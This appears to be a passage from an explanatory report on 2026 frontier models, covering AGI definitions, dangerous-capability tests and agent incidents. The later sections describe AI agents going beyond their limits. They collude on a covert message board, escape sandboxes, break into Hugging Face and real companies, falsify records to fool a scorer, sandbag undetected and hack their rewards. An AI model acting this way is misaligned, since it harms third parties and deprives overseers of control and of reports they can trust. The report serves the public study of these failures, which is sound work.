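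TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out a more serious error. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is the fairer comparison. But the headline overstates the harness's role. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two memory features, it scored only 38.3 per cent, and that was on the easier public games. Good memory alone doesn't get a model to 99.9 per cent, so most of the improvement from Sol to Astra must have come from the model.

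The foundation had good reasons to distrust special harnesses. In one of its early trials, Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero either way. The researchers had put their own understanding of certain games into the harness. OpenAI's memory features contain no such hints and only let the model retain what it has worked out, as the human players could.

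The adapter score therefore seems the better measure of whether Astra, as OpenAI sells it, can learn a new game as efficiently as a person. The Standard score is better for ranking companies, because every model works under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both and still thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores still differ between the two, and thezvi quotes 100 per cent on one harness and 70.3 per cent on the other. Rivals have also caught up with the top scores. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent, though it didn't name the harness.

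### How well do people do?

The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Both can be right, because the foundation means that each game was solved by at least one person.

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people trying most games, according to its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It kept a game in the set if at least two people finished it without help. All ten players finished one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42 per cent. Partial credit for unfinished games would bring the average score near OpenAI's estimate.

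With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck and is a stricter standard than the average tester. Even on the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, compared with 48 for the average person, and its games were harder.

People's one disadvantage was time. They attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes a game, while the designers had allowed for up to 20. Human attempts were far cheaper, at about $13 each before bonuses, compared with about $340 a game for Astra's 99.9 per cent run on the 55-game set. GPT-6.2 Astra has cut that to about $75 a game.

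Astra has beaten ARC-AGI-3 by the foundation's own criterion, which is to match human efficiency on games the system hasn't seen before. The foundation doesn't conclude that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, and small games with fixed rules and a definite end are a narrow sample of those skills. The games also test only quick learning, not whether a player remembers what it learned after the session ends.

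### Good at proofs, bad at hints

Astra's abilities are most uneven between mathematics and ordinary judgement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. It also says the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question open since the 1970s about whether loops can cover every link in a network exactly twice. thezvi quotes users who say GPT-6.2 Astra proved things other models couldn't, including one who said it finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. These are individual reports, but they fit the test results.

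The same model often misjudges what people want from it. The 30 staff at the company Every tried GPT-6.2 Astra on their real work before its release. Every said that nobody there loved it and that it stopped too soon when asked to build a complete piece of software. Altman conceded that OpenAI has "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". Several users get good results by having another company's model give Astra its instructions and keep it on track. That is a sensible way to use a model that is brilliant at some kinds of work, but the need for it counts against the autonomy that the Charter requires.

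The evidence is mixed. On the safety part of GDPx, a workplace benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 per cent, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. thezvi doubts that such scores measure alignment well. But asking permission is part of good judgement, and 37.6 per cent is low enough that a reader can accept the result and also share his doubts.

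The *ARC-AGI-3* paper offers an explanation for this pattern that resembles Marcus's forecast for Astra. It argues that today's reasoning models can automate work in a field only if they know enough about the field and a computer can check their answers. A program can check a formal proof, but it can't check whether a report was what the boss had in mind. The paper predates Astra, whose success at unfamiliar games suggests that it relies less on prior knowledge of a field than earlier models did. The explanation still accounts well for the difference between proofs and hints.

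### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people who say AGI is here don't deny these weaknesses. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), the engineer Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the important step was from systems built for one task to systems that can attempt almost any task a user describes. They compared the models of that time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and awkward but is now widely recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues added that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no human has either.

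This is a good reply to anyone who treats each new failure as proof that a model isn't general, but it works less well against the objection that models lack lasting memory. Einstein could have learned Mandarin, and people are general partly because they can fill the gaps in what they know and keep what they learn. Lacking that ability is therefore a more serious limitation than lacking a particular skill.

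Brockman's claim is more tentative than "the AGI era" suggests. He told reporters that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about now, and that "it might be about this model". Huang's claim was blunter, and Marcus called it an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI, because he helped write *A Definition of AGI* and now cites ten tougher requirements from a bet. Some of those requirements do look closer to superintelligence. But Marcus could still deny that Astra is AGI without them, because a model that stores no lasting memories can't reach 100 on the definition he helped write.

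Others, including Altman, Narayanan and Kapoor, see little use in the term "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers shouldn't organise their field around it, and its long table of rival definitions helps to show why. Todd also prefers more specific milestones, such as AI that can automate programming, scientific research or most remote work.

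But Todd defends drawing a line at the human level. An AI that can do only some of what people do is a tool that makes them more productive, while one that can do almost all of it is more like an addition to the workforce. He expects the second kind to change economic growth itself, so he worries that calling today's models AGI will make people complacent. If they believe AGI is already here and life goes on much as before, they may conclude that it was never a big deal.

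### Which definitions does Astra meet?

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A system that can attempt almost any task someone describes (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | It has the breadth, and the definition tolerates flaws |
| "Emerging" AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | Weaker models had this grade by about 2024 |
| Human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes with the Provider Adapter, no with the Standard harness | It needs its own memory features |
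| "Competent" AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Cannot be scored | There is no agreed set of tasks |
| Better than the median adult in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Cannot be scored | Good tests are missing for several faculties |
| 100 points for ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost certainly not | It doesn't store lasting memories in the model itself |
| Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not shown | The games cover only a small range of skills |
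| Better than humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | No | It does little physical work and leaves much office work unfinished |

The results are the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models meet definitions that require breadth or quick learning within a single task, but not those that require dependable work or lasting learning. Most of the practical consequences that people expect from AGI would require both dependable work and lasting learning.

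## How dangerous are the capabilities of existing systems?

An AI system can be too unreliable for an employer to use and still be dangerous, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an AI agent breaks into a network in one attempt out of ten, someone who runs it twenty times has about an 88 per cent chance of getting in at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. So the faults that keep GPT-6 Astra and its successor from meeting the stricter definitions of AGI don't make them safe. Since danger doesn't depend on generality, developers set capability thresholds separately for each field.

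OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. The company publishes a model's ratings in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The July ratings below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the November ones from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). thezvi quotes the November card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
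|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Critical | High | High |

In July OpenAI said it was "treating" its models as High, which a cautious company might do without being sure that they qualified. In November it went further and said it had determined that the new models meet the thresholds.

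### How testers measure a dangerous ability

Testers measure dangerous capabilities with tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, such as answering hard laboratory questions or breaking into a mock company network, because they can't let a model try to help start a real epidemic. They also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on and which people to compare it with. Somebody then has to judge whether the result crosses a threshold.

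The independent evaluator SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. Some had every safeguard of the public product. In another, OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and block them. One more lacked both the classifiers and the refusals that OpenAI normally trains into the model. With the classifiers off, the model scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult research questions, compared with a baseline of 21.6 per cent for experts with doctorates, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio left out any question the model refused to answer, so the score measures what the model knows, and an ordinary customer would get much less out of it.

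Comparing the versions also exposed a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. In one test, SecureBio asks models for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. With the classifiers off, earlier models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if somebody had got past the classifiers.

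Test scores can overstate a model's capabilities if the answers were in its training data. They can understate them if the testers didn't find the best way to prompt the model, or if it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Those tests don't show that it sandbags without prompting. But GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, so a reassuring score is now weaker evidence than an alarming one.

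### Breaking into computers

In August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, and it tightened its controls as a precaution while it investigated. By 1 September the company had more evidence and said that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

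OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two conditions, either of which is enough. One is that a model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. The other is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

The Indian Express article *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Google's V8 browser engine that became public between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cutoff at the end of April. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws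 that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The unreported flaws are the strongest of this evidence, because Astra can't have memorised them. But the first condition requires success against many critical systems, and these examples cover only browser software and one operating system. OpenAI relied partly on its own judgement to get from those examples to "many".

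Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, make the rating easier to believe. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does confidential research, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, but GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had planted a way into its earlier networks, but the models had to find their own way into Zero Energy.

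Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this network, since a model with a true success rate of only 78 per cent would manage such a streak about one time in twenty. They are weaker evidence about other networks. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that Zero Energy was smaller and simpler than a real company's systems, with no cloud services, no real users and no security team watching for intruders. The test therefore couldn't show whether the model would have gone unnoticed. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the mock network was probably better protected than many real ones, and AISI regards the results as a minimum.

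AISI also tested the models without the protections that customers get. The public version of GPT-6 Astra will review code for weaknesses but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account checks around Astra might still stop some of the prompts it doesn't refuse, which are about one in twelve. In November OpenAI found that its new models had become easier to trick in some respects, and it adjusted what they refuse. thezvi thinks the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

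People disagree about how much protection the safeguards provide. On 5 November OpenAI announced a specialised model for approved security teams, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that GPT-6.2, released two weeks later, made comparable abilities publicly available, and that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. OpenAI replies that the public version has stricter limits and that customers need separate approval to use its cyber functions. PYMNTS could be right about what the model can do, but its warning to banks follows only if attackers can get past those limits.

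The limits also apply only to OpenAI's products. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, OpenAI's refusals may delay the spread of these abilities by about a year.

### A warning about encryption

On 2 December three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies did not name the systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, and they saw no immediate and widespread threat. They did expect criminals and hostile states to get such abilities eventually. (They call today's frontier models "super intelligence", a much looser use of the word than most researchers would accept.)

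Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supported the government's call to move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the change can't wait until quantum attacks are possible, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

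Anthropic had also just published four papers that it produced using unreleased Claude models. They are about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The main result is a method that would in theory let a quantum computer solve some of the underlying problems faster than any previously known method, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

A method can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old method takes n³ steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes a million times n². The new method is faster only for keys larger than a million. Anthropic said it tried and failed to turn its result into a practical threat (ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security*, 2026). It still considers the two standards among the strongest available, though it has less long-term confidence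 in the kind of lattice they use. IBM, which helped develop the standards, warned that later improvements could lead to more effective attacks (Mint's *Anthropic's AI research rattles encryption debate*).

These papers are probably not the whole reason for the government's warning. The agencies and companies are urging everyone to adopt the family of standards that the main paper studies, which would be odd if that paper were their chief worry. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been "briefed on something" and couldn't yet give all the details. thezvi quotes him as saying that there are worse things than cracking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Outsiders can't judge how serious the undisclosed discoveries are until someone publishes them. The published discoveries show that AI can contribute new mathematics to code-breaking,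 but they don't include a usable attack.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to teach themselves tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They spent up to eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

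Four people in the AI group, or 5.2 per cent, completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the other group, or 6.6 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the others would succeed.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some of the other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the individual steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance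 of success on a typical one by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. That makes sense if the hard part is handling cells and equipment, which people learn better by watching than by reading. The models also often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners would have had trouble spotting the errors.

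The trial provides little evidence about how close anyone is to making a weapon. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But a determined person could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, and the trial used models from mid-2025.

Today's models know more, though the recent changes are uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test but did worse on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change. thezvi notes that the model did slightly worse on the tests OpenAI uses for its High level and slightly better on those for Critical. He doubts that it deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident, partly because it may have been sandbagging.

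These scores don't overturn the trial's result, because models already beat experts on such tests in 2025, when the beginners gained so little from using the models. But Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training can tell good advice from bad and know what to ask next, so their results are more reassuring about amateurs than about a trained biologist who wants to do harm. A lack of laboratory skill would also matter less if machines did the laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Stephen Turner, 2026) describes a new test of how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model can carry out on its own. A simulation leaves out much of what defeated the beginners, so a good score would still need checking in a real laboratory.

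### Changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person arguing for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

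The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved ratings by 4.6 points more than that. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but these debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

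The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. These limits cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from volume rather than special insight into its audience, and it might well shrink in a spoken conversation.

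Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to give some of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect wore off within months. When the researchers asked people about the policies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading matters less when someone can get a payment or a vote the same day. The participants had signed up to chat with a machine for a quarter of an hour, but a political campaign would have to persuade voters to do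 so. A shift in opinion on a 100-point scale also does not necessarily change a vote.

OpenAI's November card has no persuasion rating to compare these results with. Help Net Security lists harmful persuasion among the risks the framework covers, but the categories OpenAI now tracks in the card are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model could become much more persuasive without crossing a threshold in any of those categories.

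### What people have done with these abilities

Recorded misuse is much less dramatic than the test results. Some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions went down for days after what Engadget calls an AI-powered hack. That label could cover anything from a criminal using a chatbot to polish an email to one letting an agent run the whole attack. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The biology evidence above comes entirely from tests. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the company without being told to, so it belongs in a different category from misuse.

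Fewer AI-assisted attacks have been recorded than one might expect if breaking into a company network with AI costs $168. The safeguards may be working, criminals may be slow to adopt new tools, or the tests may exaggerate what a model can do against a defended network. Some cases may also go unrecorded because victims often can't tell whether an intruder used AI.

Timing probably explains part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra had been public for only three months by early December, and its predecessor failed Zero Energy every time. Much of the misuse recorded so far must therefore have involved weaker models. So it is a poor guide to what people could do with the current ones if they got past the safeguards.

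OpenAI is telling the software's maintainers about the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found, which is the kind of defensive use that Narayanan and Kapoor count on. The National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to disconnect outdated systems and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Peter Haigh, one of its technology chiefs, said that only the urgency of this advice was new, so many organisations have evidently had years to follow it and have not done so.

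## Were the 2026 incidents engineering faults or a loss of control?

No criminal directed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. LeCun says that they did what OpenAI had asked and that the sandboxes were full of holes. People who fear a loss of control say that the agents exceeded the limits they had been given while pursuing a goal, and that a more capable system with the same tendency could do far more damage.

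Most of the evidence comes from two long reports published on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written.

### A test with impossible tasks

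The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

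Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into through the assigned flaw. The instructions allowed only that flaw and stated that any other method would fail. An agent with an impossible task could therefore obey only by giving up, which this model rarely did.

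OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and on 8 July some of them began using it to leave messages for one another. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model has solved.

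The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and METR thinks they could have passed by submitting those flags. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

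By 9 July agents had used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to get full access to the internet. The next day one found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online, and on 11 July agents began running commands on Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part. In less than 13 hours they went from a foothold in one small part of the company's infrastructure to administrator-level access in several parts. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

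### What the agents wrote about their motives

METR could read the private reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs. Saying that an agent "wanted" or "knew" something is shorthand for what this reasoning contains, and it may not show everything that caused the behaviour.

METR had an AI system sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 were more broadly interested in credentials and shared infrastructure. METR did not check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's report describes the agents as cheats looking for answers online. METR thinks understanding the scorer mattered more to them, which is closer to Amodei's description of agents trying to hack their grader.

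As LeCun would expect, none of these motives is a desire for power for its own sake. But the 66 agents with a general interest in credentials gathered access that might prove useful later, which looks rather like the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom described. They were also taking a hacking test, though, and gathering credentials is part of hacking. The agents showed much less interest in protecting themselves. Several agreed to risky experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might help the others, and another agent told one of them to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

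The agents' awareness of what they were doing is harder to reconcile with LeCun's reading. In METR's evidence, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that attacking outside infrastructure "is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. This evidence came out a month after Fortune (2026) concluded in late July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and it contradicts that conclusion. Fortune had inferred this from the view of Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

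Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

The agents also falsified small parts of their own records, in about 7 per cent of the runs METR examined. Their reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive people. This distinction matters for judging motive, but it is less reassuring than it seems because a record falsified to fool a scorer can also mislead a person who relies on it.

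METR's findings have serious limits. The researchers couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed no lies but could not rule them out. They also did not examine the question the two sides most need answered, which is whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

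### How OpenAI found out

LeCun is on firm ground when he says that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, because it had several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI's own chronology is rather damning:

- In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in the package service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour around that time.
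- On 27 June a security alarm led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service out. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.
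- On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages and reached the internet again.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents inside its systems, and on 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model.

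By then the attack had been over for a week. A large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

For about twelve days, OpenAI had lost control of these agents in the ordinary sense that it didn't know what they were doing. It could still switch them off as soon as it looked, unlike in the permanent loss of control that Christiano and others fear. But switching agents off did not undo everything they had done. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

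OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board in early July. If so, their decision to restart the tests looks more like negligence than recklessness. The staff who had investigated the earlier break-in knew more. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's response, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what the leaders understood.

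### Anthropic's breaches and a government test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were searching for flags in fictional companies' networks. Their instructions set no limits on where to look and said that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, they did have access, so they did not break out of a closed environment to reach those systems.

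The three models involved behaved quite differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on attacking. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, after going to great lengths to open an account there. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.
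- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That seems fair for the research model and mostly fair for Mythos 5, though Anthropic says Mythos 5 went too far regardless of what it believed. It is much less convincing for Opus 4.7. In two of its runs, the model misunderstood its instructions and decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, but a careful human tester who found a real company's customer records would stop and ask.

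The third case involved AISI, the British government body whose tests of Astra were discussed earlier. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, AI agents in its tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, but these counts can't be used to compare the models without knowing how many runs each had. AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on 28 July and ended the tests. The attempts had failed, and AISI knew of no harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

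The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what they must not do with it. That supports LeCun's reading. Yet Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated how severe the activity would be.

The incidents are unlikely to have been publicity stunts to show off powerful products, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face discovered the July attack independently, and AISI has no model to sell.

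### Where both readings are true

| Incident | Did the instructions set a limit? | Did the agents recognise it? | Would better containment have prevented it? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes, they allowed only one method | Often, in so many words | Yes, but a partial repair failed within days | Agents took credentials, code and private data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not on where to look | It saw that the target was real and continued | Yes | It reached a company's database and credentials |
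| Claude Mythos 5 | Not on where to look | It suspected the truth, then dismissed it | Yes | Malicious code ran on 15 systems |
| Anthropic's research model | Not on where to look | It saw that the target was real and stopped | Yes | It broke into one company's application |
| AISI's agents | Not explicitly | Unclear | Only by removing access that AISI wanted them to have | None |

LeCun is right about OpenAI's and Anthropic's sandboxes. But his claim that the agents did what they were asked fits the other incidents better than the one at Hugging Face, which he was discussing. The instructions there ruled out what the agents did, and many of the agents wrote that they did.

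In a sense, OpenAI had still encouraged this conduct through training, though not through instructions. Its review of the records found that training had repeatedly rewarded such behavior. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to access the original, copied it and received full credit. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time. The site gave it no way to do this, so it took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there. Consistent with this, attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

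OpenAI calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That misalignment was itself an engineering fault, because OpenAI's graders rewarded breaking the rules. The agents did pursue a goal past their limits, but they did so as a result of that fault. The two sides still differ over how easily engineers can repair such a fault. Engineers know how to fix a leaky sandbox, but finding every task that rewards the wrong behavior, among the enormous number used in training, is much harder. OpenAI concedes that it can't ensure every training problem has a legitimate solution.

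Containment is also harder to apply to products than to tests. A company can cut a test off from the internet, but customers buy agents to browse websites, send messages and log into accounts. A better sandbox can't make an agent that ignores limits safe for that work. OpenAI says its products have other protections. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness it uses in products reduced the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold, and a second model that reviews an agent's actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in July.

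A hundredfold cut in rule-breaking is a big improvement, but how many agents still break the rules depends on the starting rate. If half of all agents would otherwise break the rules, one in 200 still would, or about 50 in a group of 10,000. The events of July also showed that agents don't fail independently when they can communicate. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents were posting there. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, more than 90 per cent of the agents already active on the board joined the attack.

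### Why good behaviour in a test is weak evidence

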